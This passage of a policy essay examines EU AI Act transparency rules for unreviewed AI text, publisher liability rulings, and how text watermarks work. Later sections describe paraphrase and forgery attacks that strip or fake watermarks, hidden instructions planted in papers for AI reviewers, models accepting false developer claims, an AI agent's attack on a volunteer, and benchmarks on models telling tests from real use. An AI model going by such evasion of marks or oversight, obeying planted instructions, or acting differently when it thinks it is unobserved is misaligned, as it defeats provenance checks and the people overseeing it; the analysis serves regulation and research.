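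Suppose a local newspaper reporter writes about a town council's decision to close a library. An editor checks and approves the article, and the website's software then uses a model to write a three-sentence summary for the top. Nobody reviews the summary, so the newspaper must label it, even though a person wrote the article. An editor could avoid the need for a label by taking a minute to check the summary. If the software also used the model to rewrite the article for people reading on phones, the whole article would need a label or a second review.

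The Quartz reporter's apparently AI-assisted stories are a harder case. The site is American, but the Act covers foreign deployers that foresee people in the EU using the output. Even if the reporter reads every story and Quartz accepts editorial responsibility, it is unclear whether less than ten minutes of writing and checking can include a deliberate examination of the facts. The guidelines set no minimum time and don't specify how many of a story's claims the reviewer must check. Ten minutes might be enough for a short earnings report whose four figures all come from one company filing, but it would hardly be enough for a story quoting several people.

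A lot of text is outside the test because people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duty to label the result, even if they post it on social media. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, counts activity as professional if it brings a regular economic benefit or is part of a business, trade, occupation or freelance work. A hobbyist with a million followers could therefore post unreviewed health stories without a label if the account earned no money, while a blogger with a small monthly income from advertising would have to label them.

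The duty probably wouldn't cover the agent that attacked the matplotlib volunteer either, if its owner ran it as a hobby. A different rule, Article 50(1), might still apply to the agent's provider. The European Commission interprets this rule as requiring agents that deal directly with people to disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for.

Article 50(4) also does not cover a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user, because only that user can see it. Even if a million people ask about the same election and get much the same false answer, none of those answers counts as published. An exemption for law enforcement also lets police post an AI-generated warning about a terrorist threat without human review or a label, where the law authorises it. An error in such a warning could be very harmful.

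### Proving that somebody read it

Readers can't see whether an editor checked an unlabelled story, so a regulator needs other evidence. One source is the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues), which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they are following the law. Those that don't sign must show this another way and can expect more requests for information.

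Commitment 4 of the code deals with the exemption for reviewed text. News organisations that are subject to editorial standards and media regulation can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describe the staff and procedures used for review. It can be proportionate to the organisation's size. Signatories must publish contact details for the person or organisation responsible, but they don't have to document the review of individual texts.

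The first draft would have required more of publishers relying on the exemption, who would have had to record the date they approved a text and a reference to its final version. In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act*, the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists objected that this could allow indirect government oversight of editorial decisions. Both countries' constitutions protect press freedom, and the unions argued that existing law and press ethics already govern editorial control. They wanted the law to presume that media outlets legally responsible for their content also have editorial control over it.

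The final code drops both requirements and gives established news organisations something close to that presumption. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) describes the separate route for media companies but does not give the reasons for the change, so it is unclear how much the unions' objections contributed.

The unions had a point, because a government that can demand to know who approved a story and when could use that power against a newspaper it dislikes. But without such records, it is hard to tell whether editors reviewed a story or only promised to. Brown Brothers Media's guidelines already promised that editors would check everything before publication, and a policy like that, with a named editor and a list of staff, would satisfy much of Commitment 4. The Commission's guidelines require more than a policy, but an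 inspector would still need to find out what happened to particular stories. Approval times could show, for example, that an editor had signed off fifty articles in an hour.

Publishers could keep these records for their own use and produce them if somebody sued over a story. The code allows signatories to record extra information about their reviews, though careless publishers are the least likely to do so.

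National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone who believes a publisher has broken the rule can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. The maximum would be €30 million for a media group with a turnover of €1 billion and €6,000 for a site with a turnover of €200,000.

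### What AI companies ask of publishers

AI companies can also require human review in their contracts, which apply outside Europe too. Anthropic's rule on medication advice is part of a requirement that covers 11 areas, including legal and financial advice to individuals and decisions about their jobs, housing and credit. The reviewer must have relevant training or experience and the authority to change the model's recommendations, and remains responsible for their accuracy. This is close to the EU's test for published text, except that a company using Anthropic's models in these areas must both arrange a review and disclose the use of AI, while a European publisher only has to do one or the other.

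Journalism is not on Anthropic's list, but Anthropic's rules against deception cover some of what careless publishers do. They forbid customers from inventing people to mislead audiences about where content came from, and from using networks of seemingly independent sites to hide a common source. If Space Daily had used an Anthropic model to write articles under the name of its invented NASA engineer, the false byline would have broken these rules, but publishing without an editor's review would not have broken them by itself.

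OpenAI's sharing policy, as written, is much stricter. People who post output on social media or show it in a livestream must first review each generation manually. They must also attribute it to themselves or their company and make it unmistakable that AI wrote it. People who publish books or stories written partly with OpenAI's models must clearly disclose what the AI did.

OpenAI may no longer apply this policy. The page was online in July 2026, but the wording it suggests to authors still names GPT-3, a model from 2020. OpenAI's more recent terms of use are looser. They require users to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, "including using human review as appropriate". *User Must Evaluate Output Before Use or Sharing* (2026), by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in online contracts, reproduces this clause from a version updated in March 2026.

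The phrase "as appropriate" leaves most of the decision to the publisher. The owner of the health site might argue that checking every story by hand isn't appropriate for a service that publishes within seconds. OpenAI could disagree and close the account, but it would first have to discover that nobody was checking the stories before publication. Readers are not parties to the contract and generally can't enforce it.

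The PEN Guild, the union for Politico's journalists, ratified its first contract with the American news organisation in 2024. The contract required management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect people's jobs. It also required AI used in newsgathering to follow Politico's ethical standards and involve human oversight.

In August 2024 the union filed grievances about two tools. One, Live Summaries, produced running coverage of events such as that year's Democratic National Convention. According to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that Politico had placed the summaries prominently on its homepage without human editing and had not corrected their factual errors. The other, Report-Builder, gave paying subscribers 500-word reports that cited journalists'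 work, with no editorial review. The arbitrator found "glaring errors" in these reports.

The arbitrator ruled on 26 November 2025 that Politico had broken the contract, partly because human oversight was missing and partly because management had failed to give notice or bargain. After months of further talks, the company agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. Both accounts come from the winning side, but they include specific findings and quotations from the ruling.

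This is good evidence that a duty placed on a publisher can work, although the ruling took 15 months. The union knew what had happened inside the newsroom, had a contract to enforce and could afford to pursue the case. An automatic site with no journalists has nobody in that position. The contract was also stricter than Article 50(4), which would have let Politico keep publishing unedited summaries if it labelled them.

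### Who answers when the text is false

A publisher can comply with Article 50(4) however inaccurate its text is. The health site could publish a false story every morning if it labelled each one. A label costs almost nothing, so a site that wants to save money will choose it over an editor unless labels drive readers away. The European Commission warns in its guidelines that following the transparency rules doesn't make content lawful. People harmed by a false statement therefore have to rely on other laws, particularly those that protect reputations.

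The most detailed ruling on such a claim is LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May from a regional court in Munich. Two publishing companies complained about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above its search results. When someone typed the name of one company's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then stated that there were indeed signs of fraud and linked the publishers to unrelated businesses.

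Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites. German courts usually hold a search engine liable for such information only after someone has told it about an obvious violation. The court decided that the overview was Google's own statement because the AI had organised the answer in its own way, added advice on what customers should do, and made claims that appeared on none of the pages it linked to.

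Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it. The overview gave a complete answer with no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had little reason to investigate. Treating it like ordinary search results would also have left the companies without adequate protection. They couldn't sue the other websites, because those sites had never made the false claims, and under the AI Act they could only complain to a regulator.

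The court issued a preliminary injunction ordering Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said it would appeal, as Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

The ruling fits the view that whoever publishes a text should answer for it, but Google was also the AI's provider. The court stressed that only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. That reasoning might also apply to a provider whose model writes for a newspaper, but the newspaper would be presenting the text as its own, and the judgment doesn't settle that case.

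The court also thought that Google could have checked the overview against the pages it was based on, at least by using control mechanisms. When the provider is also the publisher, liability gives it a direct reason to make its model check more carefully, so leaving the duty with the publisher has much the same result as expecting the model to behave differently.

Four days later another German court treated an AI Overview differently. A perfume company had objected when Google's AI mentioned its brands alongside cheaper imitations. As SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains, the Berlin court decided that users would see the text as search information and not as Google's advertising. The text closely followed the search results, and a link supported each statement. The law firm considers the two decisions compatible. The Berlin case was about trademarks, and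 its AI text contained no invented connection between companies.

American courts have not settled who is responsible for false statements made by AI models. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzlement, but the journalist checked the claim and never published it, so the case is of little help in deciding what should happen when nobody checks. LTL LED is seeking more than $100 million from Google, and says that customers cancelled contracts after a false statement appeared. A federal court returned that case to a Minnesota state court in January 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

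Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* says American courts must decide whether the legal publisher of an AI statement is the system's owner, developer or deployer. If the AI counts as a company's own product, the company may lose the protection of Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The question of who publishes an AI-generated statement is also open in England. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, calls it one of the most difficult in this area.

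These disputes mostly concern answers that an AI company shows directly to users. A newspaper that prints a false accusation under its own name is in a much more familiar legal position, whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

Even a perfect defamation law would leave many harms uncovered, because it protects only people and companies whose reputations suffer. If the health site falsely reports that the new tablet has no serious side effects, the drug company has no reason to sue. Patients might have other claims, but they would have to show that the story led them to take the tablet and that the tablet harmed them. In the €10 editor example, the site would probably pay for very little of the harm it caused, so review would not be worth its cost to the site.

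### Publishers with no editor

Many publishers are individuals. The European Commission gives the example of an AI-generated book on climate change that its author sells through an online shop. The author must label the book if no competent person has reviewed it.

One-person publishers can still use the exemption, because the guidelines don't require the reviewer to be someone other than the author. A climate scientist who checks the facts and accepts legal responsibility could probably publish the book without a label, but an author who knows nothing about the climate could not, even after reading every page. Such a small publisher's review policy under the code of practice could presumably be a single page naming the author.

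An author with no relevant knowledge is still legally responsible for the book but can't do much to make it accurate. Supporters of publisher responsibility can reply that such a person should hire a reviewer, label the book or not publish it. This is reasonable, but a model that checked its sources more carefully would still help this author more than it would help a newspaper with good editors.

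Enforcement is also weakest for small publishers. A regulator would have to identify the owner of each of the thousands of sites that NewsGuard counted before imposing a fine that might be small. Far fewer companies develop the leading models, and a change to one of them would affect every site that kept using it.

The principle that a tool cannot hold editorial responsibility doesn't by itself settle how a model should behave. Freelance writers don't hold editorial responsibility for a newspaper either, but editors still expect them to get their quotations right. A freelancer who knows that the editor is away might reasonably check the article once more before sending it.

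Supporters could answer that editors decide which freelancers to trust, and publishers can likewise choose a careful model and tell it truthfully whether anyone will review its work. A newspaper with a reputation to protect and a real risk of being sued has good reason to do both. The owner of an anonymous site that earns €200,000 a year has much less reason to.

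## The case for marking every output by machine

If a model is to take more care when nobody will check its output, the deployer has to disclose truthfully that there is no review, and a visible label relies on the publisher to add it. The owner of an anonymous news site may do neither. Some people therefore prefer a method that doesn't depend on the owner, in which the provider puts a hidden mark in everything its AI system writes so that software can later recognise the text as AI-generated. A birthday poem and an automated health story get the same mark, so the method doesn't require information about where the text will be used.

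Marking every output by machine avoids some of the problems with a stricter model. A deployer gains nothing by falsely claiming to have an editor, because the mark appears either way. An honest site gets its story as quickly as a dishonest one, with just as many claims in it. Testers also see the same behaviour as the public.

Marking also covers text that nobody has to label. The provider must mark even the unreviewed health stories that a hobbyist posts on social media. According to the European Commission, this duty extends to text that an AI agent produces for people to read, which would include a blog post like the one attacking the matplotlib volunteer.

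### The provider's duty in Article 50(2)

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark their systems' output in a form that software can read, and to make a detector available so that people can check for the mark. The methods must be effective, reliable, robust and able to work with other providers' systems, as far as this is technically feasible. The law also allows for cost and the limits of each type of content, so a provider doesn't break it merely because some marks fail.

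The European Commission does not require a mark on source code, single words, captions or messages that pass only between machines. It also exempts spelling corrections, translations, and strictly technical documents that only a limited group of staff will read. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are also exempt. Summaries do need a mark, and so do rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning.

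Human review can exempt a publisher from labelling text under Article 50(4), but it doesn't affect the provider's duty to mark that text. The provider usually adds the mark while the system is generating the text, before anyone can review it.

Systems that reached the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) gave older systems until 2 December, and that grace period has now expired (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers that don't comply face the same maximum fines as publishers who ignore the labelling rule.

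According to Bontcheva and colleagues, no single marking technique is yet good enough for images, audio, video or text inside files such as PDFs. Providers that sign the code of practice must therefore normally use both signed metadata, which is information stored with the file, and a watermark in the content itself. According to the code, text on a web page or in a chat can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough there.

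The code doesn't require a watermark in texts shorter than 200 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time). Oddly, this means the unreviewed three-sentence summary of the library story needs a visible label but is too short to need a watermark.

The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate in July 2026.

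### Hiding a pattern in ordinary sentences

A language model gives each candidate for the next word a probability, and software then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey", and readers hardly care which. A watermark uses thousands of small choices like this one to leave a pattern.

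The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed an influential way to mark a model's text in 2022. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 as the next word and "grey" 0.4. The software combines a secret key with the last few words of the text to calculate a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate. These numbers look random, but anyone with the key can recalculate them. The software then picks the word with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the word's probability.

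Say that r is 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.7 for "grey".

- "overcast": 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31
- "grey": 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41

The software writes "grey", the less likely word, because its r was higher. Over many different sentences, the software will still choose "overcast" 60% of the time.

A little calculus shows why. The chance that a word with probability p scores below x is x^p. The probability density of "grey" scoring exactly x is therefore 0.4x^(−0.6), and the chance that "overcast" scores less than that is x^0.6. Multiplying the two gives 0.4 whatever x is, so "grey" wins 40% of the time, which is the probability the model gave it. The same argument works for any number of candidates.

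Anthropic compares this kind of watermark to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random to the players, but someone who suspected the trick could check the record of the game against pi.

The detector uses the key to recalculate r for each word in the text, then adds up −ln(1 − r). It doesn't need the model or its probabilities. An r of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the total, while an r of 0.99 adds 4.6. In text written without the key, each word adds 1 on average. Marked text has a higher total because the software favoured words with a high r. A word chosen from two equally likely options adds 1.5 on average, while a word with no plausible alternative still averages 1.

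The watermark therefore needs many places where the model could have chosen a different word. Suppose that one word in five is a choice between two equally likely words, and that the model had no alternative for the rest. Suppose also that the detector's threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts.

| Words in the text | Average total without a watermark | Average total with a watermark | Marked texts detected |
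|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 220 | about 16% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | about 78% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,200 | about 98% |

If every word in the 200-word text were such a choice, its total would average 300 and the detector would rarely miss it. Detection depends heavily on both the length and the type of text.

Each r depends on the words before it, so changing one word can also affect the r values of the words that follow. If the software uses the previous four words, one change can spoil five values of r. When someone changes a quarter of the words at random, only 24% of the words are both unchanged and preceded by four unchanged words. In this example, the detection rate for the 2,000-word text would fall from 98% to about 10%.

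Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported a similar drop for OpenAI's detector. It catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false alarm rate of 1%, but 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

### SynthID-Text and Claude

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each word by tournament. The software draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can enter more than once. It then uses the key and the preceding words to assign each candidate a 0 or a 1 for every round, and the candidate with the higher number wins its match. Ties are broken at random.

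Suppose the first round pairs "overcast" with "grey" and "overcast" with another "overcast". In that round "grey" has a 1 and "overcast" a 0, so "grey" wins its match. "Overcast" wins the other match because both entries are the same word. In the final, "overcast" has a 1 and "grey" a 0, so "overcast" wins the tournament. To find the watermark, a detector recalculates the numbers for every word and round. About half are 1s in ordinary text, and more than half in marked text.

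Like Aaronson's scheme, this method can leave each word's overall chance of selection unchanged. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind used it for some Gemini answers and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. A deployer therefore loses much less by watermarking answers than by using a model that leaves out claims or refuses.

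Claude uses a version of the SynthID-Text watermark. Anthropic announced this in August 2026 and said it was adding the watermark to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic applies it worldwide because the company has no lasting way to limit it to one region. The watermark contains no information about the user or the conversation.

Anthropic acknowledges that a short text offers too few word choices for the watermark, and a factual one may offer hardly any. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so that word can't carry the watermark. When Claude corrects only the grammar in a person's essay, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected.

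News stories leave little room for a watermark. A 300-word story about a drug trial consists largely of names, numbers and quotations that the model ought to copy exactly. The model has more choice of words when it invents a story. In the Sun-Times reading list, "Dandelion" could only be followed by "Wine", but the title of a book that doesn't exist could have continued in many ways. The fake entries would probably have carried a stronger watermark than the real ones, although no detector could have used this difference to identify which books were real.

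Even a clear result shows only that Claude was probably involved with the text at some point. It can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Claude's translations also carry the watermark, although EU law doesn't require it. If a journalist writes and checks an article in Polish and Claude translates it into English, the whole English version could test positive.

### Who marks their text, and who can check it

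Anthropic marks much of what its models write. By early December 2026, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The watermark applies in Anthropic's own apps, in its service for developers and, for nearly all these models, through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers can't turn it off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

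The watermark may be unreliable for six of the older models if a developer changes the settings that control how freely the model chooses its words. Those settings have ordinary uses, so a news site's developers might disable the watermark without meaning to.

OpenAI has taken a narrower approach. In October 2026 it was a few weeks away from marking text from ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in the EU, as Rijo reported. Developers who connect their own software to its models had to opt in to marking. This leaves a serious gap for unreviewed publication, because an automatic news site would normally use the models this way.

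The law only partly closes this gap. Article 50(2) applies to providers of AI systems and doesn't explicitly cover the models inside them. If a health site builds its own writing software around OpenAI's model, the site's owner may count as the provider and have to mark the output. This is the same owner who might not bother with an editor or a label. Anthropic avoids this problem by building the watermark into the model's output.

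Marking is even harder to enforce for models that anyone can download. Providers of open-source AI systems have to mark their systems' output, but a person who runs the model on their own computer can remove the watermarking code. That person may be breaking the law, but the provider has no practical way to stop them.

Ordinary readers can't yet check text for Claude's watermark. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to regulators, the police, media organisations, fact-checkers, researchers, educational bodies and EU civil society groups, as well as some businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published in October 2026, calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. OpenAI is also starting with a small audience of researchers.

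The code of practice lets providers limit access to the detector for now, because results for plain text may be misleading. Providers must still give access to experts with a legitimate need, and must open the detector more widely once the technology is reliable enough. The precaution is sensible, but a reader who wonders whether a machine wrote a health story has to rely on somebody else to test it.

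Checking is also cumbersome because each provider has its own key. A negative result from Anthropic's detector doesn't rule out that ChatGPT or Gemini wrote the text. Under the code, providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They could agree on a standard way to query the detectors, run a shared one, or add a public marker to the text that shows which detector to use.

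A working detector could help a company like King Features enforce its ban on AI. Suppose it receives 1,000 short articles, 90 of which come from AI systems that add watermarks. By OpenAI's figures for unedited passages, the detector would flag 72 of the AI articles and about nine written by people. If the freelancers who used AI had first changed a quarter of the words, it would flag only 15 of the AI articles and the same nine written by people. More than a third of the flagged writers would then not have used AI.

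### Forged and missing watermarks

A watermark is still better evidence than the guesses that programs such as Pangram make from style. The technology blogger Goedecke points out that a person can easily write a bit like Claude but is much less likely to reproduce its watermark by accident.

*Provenance, Not Proof*, an analysis from the United Nations University, describes an attack on AI watermarks that researchers at ETH Zurich presented in 2024. They sent many requests to watermarked models and learned enough about the patterns to remove them from AI text or add them to human text. They succeeded more than 80% of the time, for less than $50. The attack was on earlier schemes, so Claude's watermark may be harder to forge. But if forgery is this cheap, someone could frame a journalist for using AI.

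In May, the European Commission (2026) published a study of text-marking techniques that treats resistance to forgery as part of reliability. The study describes the existing techniques as promising.

A missing watermark is much weaker evidence. The text may be too short for the mark to be detected, come from an unmarked model or have passed through a paraphrasing program. Careless publishers can therefore avoid detection quite easily, and those who are caught will mainly be the ones who don't try. This may still be a large group, since someone who won't pay for an editor may not put much effort into hiding their use of AI.

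### Content credentials for files

Images and documents can carry a content credential, a record in the C2PA format, which camera manufacturers and makers of photo-editing software also use. The record can show which tool made or changed a file, what the tool did and when. It also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. The company behind the tool then signs the record with a secret key.

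To check a credential, software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It also uses the company's public key to confirm the signature, and checks that the key belongs to a trusted signer. The hashes won't match if someone has altered the picture, and the signature check will fail if someone has altered the record. A valid credential is therefore much stronger evidence than a watermark, which gives only a probability.

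Credentials are also much easier to lose. Taking a screenshot, converting the file or saving it again can remove the record, often by accident. OpenAI says uploading and sharing can too, and that its provenance signals don't identify who created the content or why. Anthropic attaches credentials to image files such as PNGs and JPEGs and has a free public tool for checking them. If the record survives, readers can confirm that Claude made a chart in a health story, but not that it wrote the text.

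C2PA works for text mainly when the text is inside a file such as a PDF. The specification also describes a way to store a credential in plain text using invisible characters. But a website that removes unusual characters would delete the credential, and copying one paragraph out of an article would leave either no credential or one that no longer matches. A statistical watermark survives copying better because it is in the choice of words and adds no hidden characters.

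### Did anyone check it?

Suppose two health sites publish the same story, which Claude wrote from a press release. One publishes it automatically. At the other, a medical journalist first spends an hour comparing every claim with the trial report, finds no mistakes and changes nothing. The two texts are identical, so their watermarks are too. At a third site, a person rewrites the press release without checking any of it, and that story has no watermark.

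The watermark is therefore almost no help to a reader deciding whether to trust the story. Bontcheva and colleagues accept this limit for visible labels, which they say are meant to tell people that a text is artificial, not whether it is trustworthy. UNU makes the same point about Claude's watermark, calling it "a provenance signal, not a truth signal".

Editing weakens a watermark, but the watermark's strength doesn't reliably show whether anyone reviewed the text. A good editor may find little to change, so a reviewed story can keep a strong watermark. A paraphrasing program can also weaken the watermark by changing every sentence, without checking a single fact.

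A metadata field for human review would address the gap more directly, but the code of practice doesn't ask for one. It encourages providers to record the name of the AI system, the company behind it, the time and, for altered content, the type of change. They may also add the model's version. A provider has all this information when its system produces the file, but it can't know then whether an editor will later read the text.

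The publisher would have to add the information about review and sign it. C2PA is well suited to this because a later user can add a signed record that refers to the earlier ones. The hash would tie the editor's approval to one exact version of the article. If the newspaper's software then used a model to rewrite the article, the approval would no longer match the text, and the EU's exemption from labelling would also lapse.

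The signature would prove who claimed that the article had been reviewed, but not that the claim was true. Brown Brothers Media could have repeated its promise of human fact-checking in metadata thousands of times a month. A yes or no also wouldn't show how thorough the review was, since an editor who spent an hour checking the facts and one who only corrected the commas could both answer yes.

Signed approvals would still be harder to fake convincingly than a general policy. Reliable timestamps would make it possible to spot implausibly fast reviews, and a court or regulator could use a false entry against the publisher because it would be a statement about a specific article. If these records were public, the Scandinavian journalists' unions would have even more reason to worry about government oversight, though a newspaper could sign in its own name without identifying the editor.

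Privacy is a reason to keep this information separate from the provider's mark. The European Commission says that providers shouldn't process information about a text's creator in order to mark it. The code similarly recommends that any personal information a user asks to include go in a separate part of the metadata.

Even without a review field, watermarks could help regulators enforce the labelling rule. An inspector could test the articles on a news site and pick out those about public health or politics that have a watermark but no visible label. The publisher would then have to show that each article qualified for the human-review exemption, or that the AI had only translated or lightly edited it. This is probably the best use of watermarks for unreviewed text, because the inspector can ask the publisher for the information the watermark lacks.

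A watermark does not protect the first readers of a false story. If the health site's model invents a quotation from a doctor, the invented words will carry the same watermark as the accurate ones, and the site will publish them all within seconds. Only a check before publication, by the model or a person, could remove the quotation in time.

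## Can a model tell whether anyone will check?

If a model is supposed to take more care when nobody will review its work, it needs a way to tell when that is the case. It receives only the system prompt, the request, any accompanying documents and a list of the tools it can use. Review happens later and elsewhere, so the model has to infer from context whether it will happen or rely on what someone tells it.

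### What a request gives away

| Context signal | What it shows | How it can mislead | Who can falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement in the system prompt | What the deployer says about review | The editor may have left since, or may only correct spelling | The deployer |
| A user's claim | What the person typing says will happen | The user may wrongly expect somebody else to check | Anyone who can type a request |
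| Access to a publishing tool | The model may be able to put text online itself | The tool may only add the story to an editor's queue | The deployer, who names and describes the tool |
| A finished-page format, with a headline and web code | Somebody wants text that looks ready to publish | Editors also ask for drafts in this format, and web designers ask for sample pages | Whoever writes the request |
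| No conversation, only a single automatic request | Software probably sent it | The software may pass the answer to a person | The deployer |
| A scheduled run, such as one at 5 a.m. every day | Probably nobody is at the keyboard | An editor may read the story at eight | The deployer |

Most of these signals are better evidence of publication than of review. Suppose the health site and a newspaper both use software that sends a model the same press release at 5 a.m. and asks for a finished web page. The health site publishes the page at once, while an editor at the newspaper reads it before it is published. If the two requests are identical, no model can tell which page will be reviewed.

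*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) makes a similar point about testing. It treats a system's behaviour as the product of the model, the software around it and the context, including who oversees the system. Someone who examines only the model can't work out the other two, and a model that examines only its instructions has much the same problem working out whether anyone will check its output.

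A publishing tool is probably the best evidence in the table that text will become public, and the deployer can easily make that evidence clearer by describing what the tool does. The name "publish" alone is ambiguous, but a description such as "posts immediately to the public site, with no approval step" leaves little doubt.

A deployer's statement that nobody will review a story is also more believable than a promise that somebody will, because admitting it brings the deployer no obvious advantage. The statement could still be false, and *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that a person told that nobody is watching can reasonably doubt it, since it might be part of a test. A model that wrongly believed the deployer would waste a few searches. Many requests, like Buscaglia's, may not mention review, and for those the model needs a default.

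Users' claims are much weaker evidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five AI models that they had helped develop them, and all five rejected the claim. The researchers then asked the models to write a test that only a real developer could pass. Claude declined. ChatGPT wrote some questions but maintained that good answers would prove knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote tests, marked the answers and accepted the claim without proof of identity.

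This was a small, staged experiment, but someone posing as a newspaper editor could presumably persuade some models in the same way. Qwen and Mistral also wrote that the new status gave the user no extra access. A mistake about an editor would be similarly harmless under a rule that could only make a model more careful.

Even the source material can contain false signals. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), researchers have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. A public relations firm could likewise hide a line in a press release saying that a medical editor had already approved every claim.

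### When half the warnings are wrong

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests for articles, 200 of which will be published unreviewed, and it classifies each kind correctly 80% of the time. It flags 160 of the unreviewed articles and misses 40. It also flags 160 of the 800 articles that an editor will review, so half of its 320 flags are wrong. A model that always assumed an editor would review the article would also be right 80% of the time, but it would never flag an unreviewed one.

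The result depends heavily on how common unreviewed articles are.

| Share of requests that go out unreviewed | Unreviewed articles flagged | Reviewed articles flagged | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |

Whether wrong warnings matter depends on what the model does next. Suppose each article has ten claims, each 5% likely to be false. As before, a true claim is worth 1, a published false one does 9 of harm, and a good editor catches 80% of errors. If the model runs extra searches that find every false claim, each unreviewed article gains 4.5 and each reviewed one gains 0.9. In the 20% case, the searches are worth 864 in all, not counting the time they take. At half a minute per article, the searches prompted by wrong warnings would take 80 minutes and would still catch some errors that the editors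 would have missed.

If the model refuses instead, readers lose 160 reviewed articles worth 8.6 each and 160 unreviewed ones worth 5 each, a total loss of 2,176. The other 40 unreviewed articles are still published.

Refusal can still make sense for more dangerous text. Suppose an article giving dosing advice does 8 units of good if a doctor reviews it and 20 units of harm if nobody does. If 20% of articles are unreviewed, refusing every flagged request does 1,920 units more good than harm. If only 5% are unreviewed, it does 720 units more harm than good, because the model refuses almost five reviewed articles for each unreviewed one. A provider that wanted its model to refuse when it infers that nobody will review the text would therefore need a fairly good estimate of how many of its customers skip review.

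### Can models tell a test from real use?

Researchers have studied a related skill, whether a model can tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, chosen from a list of 20 to suit that model. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones, so today's models may well score higher.

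An earlier benchmark, published by Needham and colleagues in 2025, tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. An agent that publishes may therefore have more clues about its situation than a model that only receives a press release.

One of the 20 questions in *EvalDetectBench* asks whether a subtly incorrect answer would harm anyone in the real world, which is close to what a model writing for the public needs to know. The researchers treat the models' scores as an upper limit, since a model that fails when asked directly is unlikely to notice unprompted.

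The models were also influenced by writing style, which should have been irrelevant. In a separate comparison of six models, all six judged transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use. Style could similarly mislead a model looking for signs of an editor.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a much sharper contrast. GPT-5.2 recognised 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests, but it mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. If one conversation in a thousand were a test, about 98% of the conversations it flagged as tests would be real.

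GPT-5.2 relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The false alarms mostly involved people testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The web designer who wants a sample news page would cause the same kind of mistake, because the story looks meant for publication but nobody will read it.

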